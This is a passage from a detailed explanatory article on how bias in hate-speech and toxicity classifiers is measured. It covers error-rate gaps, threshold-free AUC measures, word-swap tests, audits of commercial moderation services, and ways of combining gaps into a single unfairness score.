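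The distortion is always upwards, because the two distances can't add up to less than the difference between the groups. Huang and colleagues don't say whether their overall rates include authors without a label. The problem is easy to fix by calculating the overall rate from labelled texts only, or by publishing the two groups' rates.

The same thing happens with mention-based groups, where many comments mention no group. If those comments count towards the overall rate, FPED reflects both whether mentioning any identity makes a false positive more likely and whether the classifier treats comments about women and comments about men alike.

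### What changes with more groups

Huang and colleagues merged four ethnic groups into white and non-white, a choice that affects FPED even if all the merged groups have the same FPR. Suppose the FPR is 10% for white authors and 20% for non-white authors, and each group wrote half of the harmless texts. The overall FPR is 15%, and each group is 5 points away from it, so FPED is 10 points. If the non-white authors are split into Asian, Black and Latino authors, each with an FPR of 20%, the overall FPR is still 15%, but four groups are now 5 points away from it. FPED doubles to 20 points, although the classifier's predictions are the same.

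FPED and FNED cannot exceed 1 when there are two groups, but they can be much larger with enough groups. *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification* (Liu and Avci, 2019) reports an FPED of 2.77 and an FNED of 3.51 for an ordinary toxicity classifier, measured on templates like those of Dixon and colleagues.

Dixon and colleagues report an FPED of 74.13 for their original classifier, which is more than a single model could reach. With 51 equally common terms, FPED is at most about 25.5, when the FPR is 0% for half of the terms and 100% for the rest. They trained each model ten times, so 74.13 is probably the total for ten models, which would be about 7.4 per model, or an average of 14.5 percentage points per term. The figure is still useful for comparison within the experiment. It fell to 52.94 when they added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles to the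 training data to balance the toxic examples containing certain identity terms.

Splitting affects other formulas differently. The table below compares four of them, in percentage points. The first two result columns use the example above. In the last column, the non-white average is still 20%, but two groups are at 10% and one is at 40%. In every column, white authors wrote half of the harmless texts and the three other groups wrote a sixth each.

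| Formula | 10%, 20% | 10%, 20%, 20%, 20% | 10%, 10%, 10%, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPED | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| Highest minus lowest rate | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Mean deviation from the overall rate (FPED ÷ number of groups) | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Mean difference over all pairs of groups | 10 | 5 | 15 |

The mean pairwise difference halves after the split because three of the six pairs now compare groups with identical rates. The mean deviation stays the same only because white and non-white authors wrote the same number of harmless texts. If white authors had written 80% of them, the mean deviation would have risen from 5 points to 6.5.

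Of the four measures, only highest minus lowest never changes when somebody splits a group into parts with equal rates. It also triples when the split reveals a badly treated group. But one tiny group can determine the result. Fairlearn's documentation has a toy example with 18 predictions for three groups. The equalized odds gap is 1.0, the worst possible value, because the classifier passed the only negative case in one group and flagged both negative cases in another.

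With three or more groups, FPED also depends on each group's share of the harmless texts. If three groups have FPRs of 10%, 10% and 20%, FPED is 11 points when the third group wrote 10% of the harmless texts and 18 points when it wrote 80% of them. Two studies could therefore find the same group FPRs but report different FPEDs.

### Three families of formulas

*Quantifying Social Biases in NLP* (Czarnowska, Vyas and Shah, 2021) reviewed 146 papers on bias in language technology and found 26 such metrics, 22 of which fit into three families. A pairwise metric, such as the TPR gap, compares groups with each other. A background metric compares each group with a reference, which can be the whole test set, as in FPED, or a privileged group. A multi-group metric summarizes all the groups' rates at once, for example as their standard deviation or the difference between the highest and lowest.

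Within each family, researchers must also choose which rate to compare, and this choice can matter more than the formula. Czarnowska and colleagues tested a sentiment classifier, which labels text positive or negative, on sentences mentioning different gender identities. FNED, which compares false negative rates, showed a marked gap for sentences mentioning cisgender people, while FPED, which compares false positive rates, showed none.

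Czarnowska and colleagues argue that a fairness metric shouldn't depend on the number of groups, and criticise FPED and FNED because neither divides by that number. Dividing helps by keeping the result between 0 and 1, but the result can still change when somebody splits a group, as the 80% example shows. Dividing can also hide a problem that affects one group out of many, so they recommend publishing each group's result whenever possible. This seems the best advice, because readers can calculate almost any gap from the individual rates and the numbers of texts, but can't recover the rates from the gap.

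Some researchers divide one group's rate by another's instead of subtracting. Czarnowska and colleagues warn that ratios exaggerate differences when both rates are low, since 1% and 2% have the same ratio as 20% and 40%. This objection is weaker for moderation because most posts on a platform are harmless. With FPRs of 1% and 2%, one group can lose many more harmless posts than the other, even though a difference of 0.01 looks negligible.

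### Why demographic parity penalises accuracy

The demographic parity gap compares the share of texts flagged in each group, and that share depends on the base rate:

share flagged = base rate × TPR + (1 − base rate) × FPR

Suppose a classifier has the same TPR and the same FPR for both groups, so that it satisfies equalized odds. Subtracting one group's share from the other's gives:

**demographic parity gap = difference in base rates × (TPR − FPR)**

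When base rates differ, a classifier with the same TPR and FPR for both groups looks less fair as it improves, provided it does no worse than chance. With base rates of 20% and 40%, a mediocre classifier with a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 10% has a gap of 10 points between the shares of texts it flags in each group. A better one, with 90% and 5%, has a gap of 17 points. A perfect one has a gap of 20 points, and one that flags texts at random has none.

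The demographic parity gap also depends on how the test data was collected. Suppose a researcher removes 250 of group B's 400 hateful texts at random, which lowers B's base rate from 40% to 20%. The classifier now flags about 34% of B's texts instead of 48%, and the demographic parity gap falls from 28 points to 14. The FPR and TPR gaps stay about the same. Because keyword searches largely determine the base rates in hate-speech datasets, a demographic parity gap may reflect the searches more than the classifier.

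According to Fairlearn, demographic parity is appropriate when the data misrepresent the world, or when they represent it accurately but the world is unjust. The first situation may well apply to dialect, given the signs of annotator bias against African American English.

### Equal error rates or equally reliable scores

A moderator reviewing flagged posts may care less about FPR than about precision, the share of flagged texts that are hateful. In the example, precision is 60% for group A (120 of 200 flagged texts) and 75% for group B (360 of 480). A related requirement for scores is calibration, which means that a given score corresponds to the same share of hateful texts in every group. For example, 80% of the texts with a score of 0.8 should be hateful, whichever group they concern.

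Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that calibration generally conflicts with a version of equalized odds that applies to scores instead of yes-or-no decisions. This version requires harmless cases to have the same average score in both groups, and hateful cases to do so too. A classifier can meet both requirements and be calibrated only if the groups have equal base rates or its scores are perfect.

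The reason is short. Let p be a group's base rate, x the average score of its harmless texts and y the average score of its hateful texts. If the scores are calibrated, the average score of the whole group must equal its base rate:

p = p × y + (1 − p) × x

Rearranging gives p ÷ (1 − p) = x ÷ (1 − y). If x and y are the same for both groups, the right-hand side is too, so the base rates must be equal. The only exception is x = 0 and y = 1, where the scores are perfect and the right-hand side is 0 ÷ 0, which is undefined.

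Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, found a similar conflict for yes-or-no decisions, using an equation that links precision to the error rates:

**FPR = p ÷ (1 − p) × (1 − precision) ÷ precision × TPR**

Suppose a classifier has a precision of 75% and a TPR of 90% for both groups in the example. With base rates of 20% and 40%, the equation gives an FPR of 7.5% for group A and 20% for group B. If the classifier instead has an FPR of 10% and a TPR of 90% for both groups, its precision is 69% for A and 86% for B. A developer can remove both differences only if the classifier makes no mistakes.

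Both results came from a dispute about COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be rated high-risk. COMPAS's developer replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Both claims were right, which is possible because the recorded reoffending rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white ones.

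How much this matters for hate speech depends on how far apart the base rates are. If they were 20% and 22%, the developer's classifier, with equal precision and equal TPRs, would have FPRs of 7.5% and 8.5%, a gap few people would worry about.

### The case against equalized odds

In *Fairness-Aware Multi-Group Target Detection in Online Discussion*, Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease (2026) argue against equalized odds for programs that detect which groups a post is about, whether or not the post is toxic. They consider the two kinds of error equally bad in this task, because mistaking a post about Latino people for one about Black people is as undesirable as the reverse. They therefore want accuracy to be the same for every group, which they call accuracy parity. They also present a proof that accuracy parity is incompatible with equalized odds unless the base rates are equal or the classifier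 guesses at random.

Their invented example has 200 posts, of which 100 are about group A and 20 are about group B. A detector with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 30% for both groups satisfies equalized odds, but its accuracy is 75% for A and 71% for B. Accuracy is lower for B because a larger share of its posts are negatives, so a larger share become false positives. A second detector has an accuracy of 77% for both groups.

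The conflict is real but narrower than they say. If both groups have the same TPR and FPR, the difference in accuracy is:

difference in base rates × (TPR + FPR − 1)

This is zero when the base rates are equal, and also when TPR + FPR = 1, which means the detector is equally accurate on positives and negatives. Gupta and colleagues describe the second case as random guessing, but it also includes a perfect detector and one with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10%. A developer can often meet the condition by moving the threshold. Dixon and colleagues, for example, chose their thresholds so that the FPR and FNR were equal on their general test set. The second detector in Gupta and colleagues' example comes close to meeting both criteria, with TPRs of 77% and 75% and an FPR of 23% for both groups.

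Their more practical worry is false positives for the rarer group. Only 16 of the 70 posts that the first detector assigns to group B are about B, a precision of 23%. A toxicity classifier trained on those labels would learn mostly from posts that aren't about B. Accuracy parity hardly helps, since the second detector is right about only 15 of the 56 posts it assigns to B, or 27%. Precision is low because B is rare, and only a detector with far fewer false positives would fix that.

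Their experiments don't settle the matter either, because the results are reported in balanced accuracy, the average of the TPR and the share of negatives that the detector gets right. On about 45,000 social media posts about seven ethnic groups, their training method reduced the difference in balanced accuracy between the best and worst groups from 21.9 points to 5.5, while a rival method designed to balance FNRs reduced it to 11.4. Any detector that satisfies equalized odds has the same balanced accuracy for every group, so the proof of incompatibility doesn't apply to this measure.

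The argument also doesn't carry over to hate-speech detection itself, where a false positive and a false negative usually harm different people. Gupta and colleagues accept that a gap in false negatives can be unjust there because it leaves some groups less protected. Accuracy parity could not detect such a gap, as shown by the equal accuracies in the first section's example.

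## What do score-based and word-swap tests detect that error-rate gaps miss?

A classifier's FPR and FNR depend on its threshold, so the gap in either rate between two groups can change when a site moves the threshold, even though the scores stay the same. Here are invented scores for eight comments that mention gay people and eight that don't.

| | Harmless comments | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|
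| Mention gay people | 0.20, 0.40, 0.60, 0.70 | 0.45, 0.82, 0.90, 0.95 |
| All other comments | 0.05, 0.15, 0.25, 0.35 | 0.55, 0.65, 0.75, 0.85 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flags two of the four harmless comments about gay people and none of the other harmless comments, an FPR gap of 50 points. It misses one of the four toxic comments about gay people and none of the other toxic comments, an FNR gap of 25 points. At 0.8, the FPR gap disappears, but the FNR gap grows to 50 points and changes direction, because the classifier now misses three of the four toxic comments that aren't about gay people. The sum of the two gaps falls from 75 points to 50, so the same classifier looks fairer.

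### Five measures without a threshold

Borkan and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the scores directly. They call the texts that mention a group the subgroup and all other texts the background. Three of their five measures are AUCs, each calculated on a different part of the data. The other two are average equality gaps (AEGs), which compare subgroup and background texts with the same label. In the measures' names, "positive" means toxic and "negative" means harmless.

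| Measure | Texts compared | What it reveals | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | Toxic and harmless texts, both from the subgroup | A low value means the classifier can't tell toxic from harmless texts about this group | 0.88 |
| BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) | Toxic background texts and harmless subgroup texts | A low value means harmless texts about the group score too high, so false positives are likely | 0.81 |
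| BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) | Harmless background texts and toxic subgroup texts | A low value means toxic texts about the group score too low, so false negatives are likely | 1.00 |
| Positive AEG | Toxic texts from the subgroup and the background | Above zero, the subgroup's toxic texts tend to score higher; below zero, lower | 0.19 |
| Negative AEG | Harmless texts from the subgroup and the background | The same for harmless texts | 0.38 |

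Each result comes from counting pairs. For the BPSN AUC, there are 16 ways to pair a toxic background comment with a harmless comment about gay people. The toxic comment has the higher score in 13 of them, and 13 ÷ 16 is 0.81. The formula for both AEGs is:

**AEG = ½ − probability that a random background text scores higher than a random subgroup text with the same label**

In the example, a harmless background comment scores higher than a harmless comment about gay people in 2 of the 16 pairs, so the negative AEG is 0.5 − 0.125, or 0.38. An AEG ranges from −0.5 to 0.5.

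The ordinary AUC for all 16 comments is 0.92, which looks fine. Here it is the average of four AUCs (the three in the table and the one for the background alone), so the two perfect ones make up for the low BPSN AUC. None of the five measures depends on the base rate, because each comparison fixes the labels of the two texts. This makes them safer than a demographic parity gap on datasets built with keyword searches.

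The measures also work for groups of authors. If every author is in one of two groups, such as women and men, each group is the other's background, so the BPSN AUC for women equals the BNSP AUC for men.

The AEGs are more sensitive than the AUCs. Borkan and colleagues simulated a classifier that scores one group's texts slightly too high, but not high enough to mix up harmless and toxic texts. The AUCs were all 0.99 or above, while both AEGs were 0.42. However, an AEG depends only on which text scores higher, not on how much higher. If every harmless comment about a group scored 0.02 and every other harmless comment scored 0.01, the negative AEG would be 0.5, its maximum, even though the difference would be too small to matter on any site.

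An AEG of zero does not prove equal treatment either. The positive AEG is a kind of average of the TPR gap over all thresholds, so gaps in opposite directions cancel. Borkan and colleagues prove only that if the positive AEG is zero, the TPRs are equal at some threshold, which may not be the one a site uses.

### A difference that all five miss

Suppose the scores for one group are more spread out than the rest but have the same averages:

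| | Harmless comments | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|
| Subgroup | 0.05, 0.45 | 0.55, 0.95 |
| Background | 0.20, 0.30 | 0.70, 0.80 |

Every toxic comment scores higher than every harmless one, so all three AUCs are 1. Both AEGs are zero. The classifier makes no mistakes at a threshold of 0.5. But at 0.6 it misses half of the toxic comments about the group and no other toxic comments. At 0.4 it flags half of the harmless comments about the group and no other harmless comments.

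Borkan and colleagues include a simulated case like this and acknowledge that none of their measures detects it. They say whether it matters depends on how the classifier is used. A plain error-rate gap would detect it at a threshold of 0.4 or 0.6, so a site that has already chosen its threshold should still calculate error rates at that threshold.

### What the five measures revealed about Perspective

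Borkan and colleagues compared the first version of Perspective's toxicity classifier with the sixth, for which Jigsaw had added harmless training examples containing certain identity terms. They tested both versions on Dixon and colleagues' 77,000 template sentences.

| Term in the sentence | BPSN AUC, version 1 | BPSN AUC, version 6 | Negative AEG, version 1 | Negative AEG, version 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
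| homosexual | 0.43 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| gay | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| lesbian | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| black | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| straight | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.26 | −0.17 |

In version 1, a harmless sentence containing "homosexual" scored higher than a toxic sentence without it more often than not. Yet the subgroup AUC for that term was 0.98, so among sentences containing it, the classifier almost always ranked toxic ones above harmless ones. It scored both too high. An error-rate gap could have revealed the false positives, but not the near-perfect ranking within the group.

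The new training examples largely fixed this for "homosexual" and "lesbian". For "gay", they raised the BPSN AUC a lot but hardly changed the negative AEG. Harmless sentences with "gay" still nearly always scored higher than other harmless sentences, but fewer of them scored higher than toxic ones.

The improvement was smaller on real comments. Version 6 did better for most groups on comments under 100 characters, the length Jigsaw had targeted with most of the new examples, but results changed much less across comments of all lengths.

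Borkan and colleagues recommend reading the five measures together because a single number could hide important differences. However, Jigsaw later combined the three AUCs into one score for a public competition.

### Changing only the identity term

All these measures compare different texts, so one group's texts may simply be harder to judge. A word-swap test removes this problem by changing only the identity term. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2018, a different team from the Garg and colleagues cited earlier) found that an ordinary toxicity classifier gave "Some people are gay" a score of 0.98 and "Some people are straight" a score of 0.02.

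They call their standard counterfactual token fairness. A classifier meets it if swapping one identity term for another never changes the score by more than a small tolerance, ε:

**|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε**

Here f is the classifier's score, x is the original text and x′ is the text after the swap. Few classifiers would pass for every text, so the usual measure is the counterfactual token fairness gap, which averages the size of the score change over all swaps for a text, then over all texts. The same classifier scored "Some people are Jewish" at 0.28, "Some people are Muslim" at 0.46 and "Some people are Christian" at 0.04. If these and "straight" are the only swaps, the gap for "Some people are gay" is (0.96 + 0.70 + 0.52 + 0.94) ÷ 4, or 0.78.

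The word-swap test needs no threshold and, in principle, no toxicity labels, so biased annotators can't distort it. But it works only for groups that a text mentions, so it can't be applied to author groups, such as age groups, in Huang and colleagues' corpus. The closest equivalent is to write the same message in two dialects, as Törnberg did.

### When a swap changes the meaning

A word swap is a fair test only if both versions should get the same score. Swapping "gay" for "straight" in the common insult "That's so gay" produces a phrase that isn't a common insult, and "black power" and "white power" are very different slogans. Garg and colleagues call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals. They warn that requiring equal scores for them can harm the more vulnerable group, because the classifier must then ignore the word that makes a comment hateful.

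They expect asymmetric pairs to be rarer among harmless comments, so they concentrate on those comments. This helps, but it requires toxicity labels again, and the "black power" example shows that harmless comments can form asymmetric pairs too.

The simplest way to pass the test is to replace every identity term with the same placeholder before the classifier sees the text, a method called blindness. Garg and colleagues tried it with 35 identity terms:

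| | Original classifier | Blind classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Swap gap on harmless comments | 0.140 | 0 |
| Swap gap for terms not on the list | 0.091 | 0.090 |
| Average FPR gap between identity terms | 0.084 | 0.039 |
| Average TPR gap between identity terms | 0.082 | 0.114 |

The swap gap fell to zero by design, and the FPR gap halved. But the TPR gap grew, so protection from abuse became less equal. The blind classifier also scored both "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" at 0.61, which treats the two sentences equally but doesn't help people who write either one.

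Garg and colleagues also trained classifiers with a penalty for giving different scores to swapped versions of a comment. The strongest penalty almost eliminated the swap gap, but the classifier then missed 83 toxic comments that the original had caught and caught only 20 that the original had missed. In 27 of the 83, the toxicity depended on which group the comment named.

A classifier can also have equal error rates and fail a word-swap test. Suppose comments about one religion are all about food and comments about another are all about politics. The classifier could label all of them correctly and still give absurd scores when the religions are swapped, because its training data contained no such combinations. Whether this matters depends on how likely such comments are to appear.

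### A Dutch test with 2,890 sentences

Bauer, Kaushal and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection*, tested BERTje, a Dutch language model trained to detect hate speech. They combined 85 terms for social groups with 34 short templates, half harmless ("hug [group]") and half toxic ("destroy [group]").

The list of terms had to suit the Netherlands, where Moroccans, for example, are a prominent minority, unlike in the United States. Swaps were also harder than in English because a Dutch adjective can change its ending with the noun. One program turned the idiom "iemand zwart maken" (literally "to make someone black", meaning to discredit a person) into the meaningless "iemand wit maken".

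Bauer and colleagues then retrained BERTje on four sets of real posts with swapped group terms and repeated the test.

| How the swapped training posts were made | Swap gap, harmless sentences | Swap gap, toxic sentences | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original classifier) | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.53 |
| A language model chose the new term | 0.011 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| A language model chose from the list of 85 | 0.001 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
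| Kept if at least as probable as the original post | 0.001 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Swapped for a similar term from a dictionary | 0.003 | 0.28 | 0.36 |

Their version of the swap gap compares final labels rather than scores, so it still depends on a decision rule. A gap of 0.36 presumably means that about 36% of swaps changed the label. For the original classifier, the gap on harmless sentences was 0.43 for terms about sexuality and 0.37 for nationality, but only 0.07 for gender and 0.03 for age.

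Retraining lowered the average of the harmless and toxic gaps from 0.24 to between 0.10 and 0.16, and Bauer and colleagues report better counterfactual fairness on average. But every retrained classifier did worse on toxic sentences, because whether it counted "destroy [group]" as toxic depended more on the group than before. Bauer and colleagues suspect that unrealistic training sentences caused this. Another possible cause is that the retrained classifiers flagged less overall. They caught 80–81% of offensive posts in the ordinary test data, compared with 91% for the original. A classifier that flags nearly every toxic template treats all groups alike on those templates, so flagging fewer leaves more room for differences between groups.

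The equalized odds gap improved at the same time, but Bauer and colleagues calculated it between seven categories, such as nationality, religion and gender. It can show that the classifier treats sentences about religion like sentences about gender, but not that it treats Moroccans like Germans.

Researchers also disagree about when swapping a group's name should leave the score unchanged. Bauer and colleagues say a fair classifier should find "All Moroccans are troublemakers" and "All Dutch are troublemakers" equally hateful. Garg and colleagues' reasoning suggests that in the Netherlands this may be an asymmetric pair, meaning one whose scores can reasonably differ, because only the first sentence repeats a stereotype about a minority. Both positions are defensible, but interpreting a swap gap requires choosing one.

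### Language models that judge implicit hate

Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When to Invoke*, used word swaps to test how large language models judge implicit hate, which relies on hints and stereotypes instead of slurs. They inserted different groups into sentences such as "[group] should not be allowed to live here" and had GPT-3.5-Turbo and Llama-3.1-8B, both old models by 2026 standards, estimate the probability that each version was hateful.

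Their main measure, sentence fairness variance, is the variance of these probabilities across the groups, averaged over all sentences. For GPT-3.5-Turbo on a collection of tweets from US extremist groups, it was between 0.112 and 0.120, depending on the set-up. The maximum possible value is 0.25, when half the versions of each sentence score 0 and half score 1. A variance of 0.113 means a standard deviation of about 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the choice of group greatly affected the model's answer.

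Some of that variation may be justified, though. An implicit attack often relies on a stereotype about one group, so the sentence may be harmless or make no sense when another group is swapped in. The variance also doesn't show which groups scored higher.

Ren and colleagues then applied FairToT, a method that gives the model a second prompt when the scores differ too much. The variance fell by more than 99.9%, to about 0.00007. But the second prompt states that the sentences differ only in the group and that their probabilities should be within 0.02 of each other. It also includes an instruction to adjust the probabilities by −0.01, 0 and +0.01 in turn. Those three numbers have a variance of 0.000067, almost exactly what Ren and colleagues report for most set-ups. The result therefore shows that the models followed the instructions, not that they judged hate more fairly. Ren and colleagues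 didn't measure accuracy, so a model that answered 0.50 to everything would have scored even better, with a variance of zero.

Their second measure, entity fairness dispersion, can miss a constant bias and can indicate bias when every group gets the same score. For each group, it replaces a blank placeholder with the group's name and calculates the variance of the resulting change in score across sentences. If a model added 0.2 to the score of every sentence about Muslims, the variance would be zero. If a model gave all groups the same score in each sentence, but the gap between that score and the placeholder's varied from sentence to sentence, the variance would be above zero.

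### Audits of commercial services

In their 2025 audit of five moderation services, Hartmann and colleagues used both kinds of test. Their score-based measure was pinned AUC, which Dixon and colleagues had introduced earlier. It is a single AUC calculated on equal numbers of texts about one group and texts from the whole dataset. Borkan and colleagues developed their five measures partly because pinned AUC is unreliable when base rates differ between groups. Hartmann and colleagues avoided this problem by balancing toxic and harmless texts within each group, but pinned AUC still merges different failures into one number. In the example with 16 comments, it would be about 0.9, which doesn't reveal the false positives.

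These are the lowest and highest results among eight target groups on ToxiGen, the machine-generated statements with mostly implicit hate:

| Service | Lowest pinned AUC | Highest pinned AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 0.68 (Black people) | 0.86 (women) |
| Google | 0.41 (disabled people) | 0.76 (women) |
| Microsoft | 0.49 (LGBTQIA+ people) | 0.71 (women) |
| OpenAI | 0.82 (women) | 0.93 (disabled people) |
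| Perspective | 0.72 (Latino people) | 0.90 (women) |

Google's result for disabled people is worse than chance, so no threshold would make it work well for them. An error-rate gap at Google's threshold couldn't have shown this. OpenAI's service performed most evenly across groups, and it was the only one whose worst results were on texts about women.

For the word swaps, Hartmann and colleagues used 34 pairs of terms, each matching a marginalised group with a dominant one. They inserted these terms into 25,738 pairs of template sentences and 9,190 pairs based on real posts. The word "gay" raised the score by 0.24 on average, compared with 0.05 for the broader label "LGBTQ+". Terms for Latino people mostly scored lower than the matching terms for white people, which fits with the services missing more hate speech against Latino people.

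Hartmann and colleagues kept the sign of each score change when they averaged, while Garg and colleagues used only its size. Keeping the signs shows which group scores higher, but a service that overrates a group in half of the sentences and underrates it equally in the other half would average zero.

The two tests gave different results for Google's service. It did badly on texts about Muslims, with a pinned AUC of 0.50 on ToxiGen, so Hartmann and colleagues expected the word "Muslim" to raise its scores a lot, but it didn't. They suggest that related words such as "Islam" may have caused the false positives. If so, a swap test that left out those related words would have missed this weakness.

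Hartmann and colleagues ran both tests in March and April 2024 and got consistent results when they repeated them in June and July, but the companies can change their services at any time.

### Average scores without true labels

Some studies compare groups' average scores without knowing which texts are toxic. *How AI Fails* ran toxic-bert, a free classifier trained on Wikipedia comments, on 10,000 tweets in African American English and 10,000 in standard American English. The average toxicity score was 0.279 for the African American English tweets and 0.148 for the others. The study concludes that the classifier is systematically biased.

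That conclusion doesn't follow, because a group's average score depends on its base rate as well as on how the classifier treats it:

average score = base rate × average score of toxic texts + (1 − base rate) × average score of harmless texts

Suppose toxic-bert gave toxic tweets an average score of 0.80 and harmless ones 0.05 in both dialects. If 31% of the African American English tweets and 13% of the standard English tweets were toxic, the average scores for the two samples would be 0.279 and 0.148. Suppose instead that 13% of both samples were toxic, but harmless tweets scored 0.20 in African American English and 0.05 in standard English. The averages would be the same even though this classifier would be clearly biased, so telling the two cases apart requires labels showing which tweets are toxic.

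The study also reports a higher "false positive rate" for African American English at every threshold between the extremes. The author calculated this rate by assuming that all 20,000 tweets were harmless, and lists the assumption as a limitation. This rate is therefore the share of tweets flagged, and the gap between the dialects is a demographic parity gap.

The tests by Sap and colleagues and by Törnberg, described earlier, give good reason to suspect that the classifier is biased. But a single pair of sentences in *How AI Fails* is better evidence than the 20,000 tweets, although it concerns religion, not dialect. "That Christian guy is pointing a gun at that lady" scored 0.68, and replacing "Christian" with "Muslim" raised the score to 0.90. Nothing else changed, so the word must have caused the increase.

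The same problem affects a larger audit of guardrails, the models that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tested three guardrails and four filters for training data on sentences from the web. Meta's Llama-Guard flagged 19.4% of the sentences that mentioned men and 30.1% of those that mentioned women. It flagged 95.9% of those that mentioned Central Americans, compared with 26.2% for other regions.

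These rates come from sentences that at least one of the four filters had already flagged. One filter flags any sentence containing a word from a list of sexual words. It flagged 47.3% of the sentences about men, 61.4% of those about women and 99.3% of those about Central Americans, so the groups' sentences differed greatly in content. A guardrail that flags sexual material regardless of whom it mentions could produce much of the difference in rates. The same caution applies when researchers rank language models by their demographic parity gap.

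Stranisci and colleagues had two students judge 500 sentences. The students would have kept 91.3% of the content that the guardrails flagged, which suggests many false positives. But the students were asked whether to remove each sentence from training data, not whether it was toxic, and the sample deliberately included extra cases on which the systems disagreed. Random samples of labelled sentences about women and about men would have been more useful, because the researchers could then have compared the FPRs for the two groups.

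## How are the gaps combined into one unfairness score?

To combine the gaps for each attribute into one score, a researcher must make several more decisions, and these can change which classifier looks fairest.

Krasanakis and Papadopoulos, in *Towards Standardizing AI Bias Exploration* (2024), divide any bias score into four parts: which groups to compare, what to measure in each group, how to compare two groups, and how to reduce all the comparisons to one number. Their software library, FairBench, lets users change each part separately. For a hate-speech classifier tested on several attributes and languages, the decisions come in roughly this order:

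1. **Error type.** The score can use FPRs, FNRs or both, as SUM-ED does.
2. **Groups within an attribute.** The researcher can use FPED, the highest rate minus the lowest, or another formula.
3. **Attributes.** The researcher can take the mean of the attributes' gaps, the largest gap, or something in between.
4. **Languages.** The researcher can calculate a gap in each language and average them, or pool all the texts and calculate one gap.

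### The average across attributes

The simplest way to combine attributes is to take the unweighted mean of their gaps, the average across-attribute bias:

**average across-attribute bias = (gender gap + age gap + country gap + ethnicity gap) ÷ 4**

There doesn't seem to be a standard formula for hate-speech classifiers. Huang and colleagues report the four attributes separately and don't average them. A very similar formula appears in medical statistics. Wastvedt, Huling and Wolfson (2023), in *An intersectional framework for counterfactual fairness in risk prediction*, study programs that predict patients' health risks. They define a "marginal" score, which is the average difference in error rates over all pairs of groups within the same attribute:

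**marginal score = sum of |rate of group a − rate of group b| over all such pairs ÷ number of pairs**

If every attribute has two groups, each attribute has one pair, and the marginal score is the unweighted mean of the gaps. Otherwise, attributes with more groups count more. If Huang and colleagues had kept their four ethnic groups, ethnicity would have six pairs and gender, age and country one each, so ethnicity would have two thirds of the weight. To weight the attributes equally, a researcher must first reduce each one to a single gap and then take the mean.

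Wastvedt and colleagues introduce the marginal score but argue for alternatives that also compare combinations of attributes. One is the variance, which measures how unevenly the differences between groups are spread. It can't replace the mean, because a classifier with the same large difference between every pair of groups would have a variance of zero.

### Four classifiers on English tweets

The first four columns of numbers in this table are Huang and colleagues' SUM-ED results for English. The other columns show the output of four rules applied to these results.

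| Classifier | Age | Gender | Country | Ethnicity | Mean | Sum | Root mean square | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.163 | 0.079 | 0.079 | 0.075 | 0.099 | 0.396 | 0.106 | 0.163 |
| Convolutional network (CNN) | 0.135 | 0.074 | 0.090 | 0.036 | 0.084 | 0.335 | 0.091 | 0.135 |
| Recurrent network (RNN) | 0.159 | 0.068 | 0.085 | 0.071 | 0.096 | 0.383 | 0.103 | 0.159 |
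| BERT | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.007 | 0.012 | 0.013 | 0.051 | 0.013 | 0.016 |

The root mean square is the square root of the average squared gap. Squaring gives large gaps more influence, so the result lies between the mean and the maximum, or equals both if all the gaps are the same. The sum ranks classifiers in the same order as the mean if they all have results for the same attributes.

Here, all four rules rank BERT (an early pretrained language model) first, the CNN second, the RNN third and logistic regression last. But BERT's poor accuracy probably explains much of its lead.

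The choice of error type matters more:

| Classifier | Mean FPED | Mean FNED | Mean SUM-ED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.067 | 0.032 | 0.099 |
| CNN | 0.058 | 0.026 | 0.084 |
| RNN | 0.074 | 0.022 | 0.096 |
| BERT | 0.008 | 0.005 | 0.013 |

The RNN is the least fair of the four on false positives and the second fairest on false negatives. It is the third fairest on SUM-ED, which combines the two.

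A tolerance for small gaps can also change the ranking. Krasanakis and Papadopoulos describe a version in which gaps below a chosen tolerance count as zero and larger gaps count only for the excess. With a tolerance of 0.08, logistic regression has a total excess of 0.083, all from age. The RNN has a total excess of 0.084, with 0.079 from age and 0.005 from country, so it drops to last place.

### When the mean and the maximum disagree

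The Portuguese results show how the mean and the maximum can differ:

| Classifier | Age | Gender | Country | Ethnicity | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 0.129 | 0.031 | 0.232 | 0.089 | 0.120 | 0.232 |
| BERT | 0.187 | 0.180 | 0.144 | 0.231 | 0.186 | 0.231 |

The two classifiers are practically tied by the maximum, but BERT is about 50% worse by the mean because all four of its gaps are large. The maximum can't distinguish between systems with the same worst case, a weakness that Krasanakis and Papadopoulos mention. The mean can hide a large gap when the others are small. The Portuguese test set has only about 280 tweets, so these numbers are more useful as an example of the arithmetic than as a ranking of the models.

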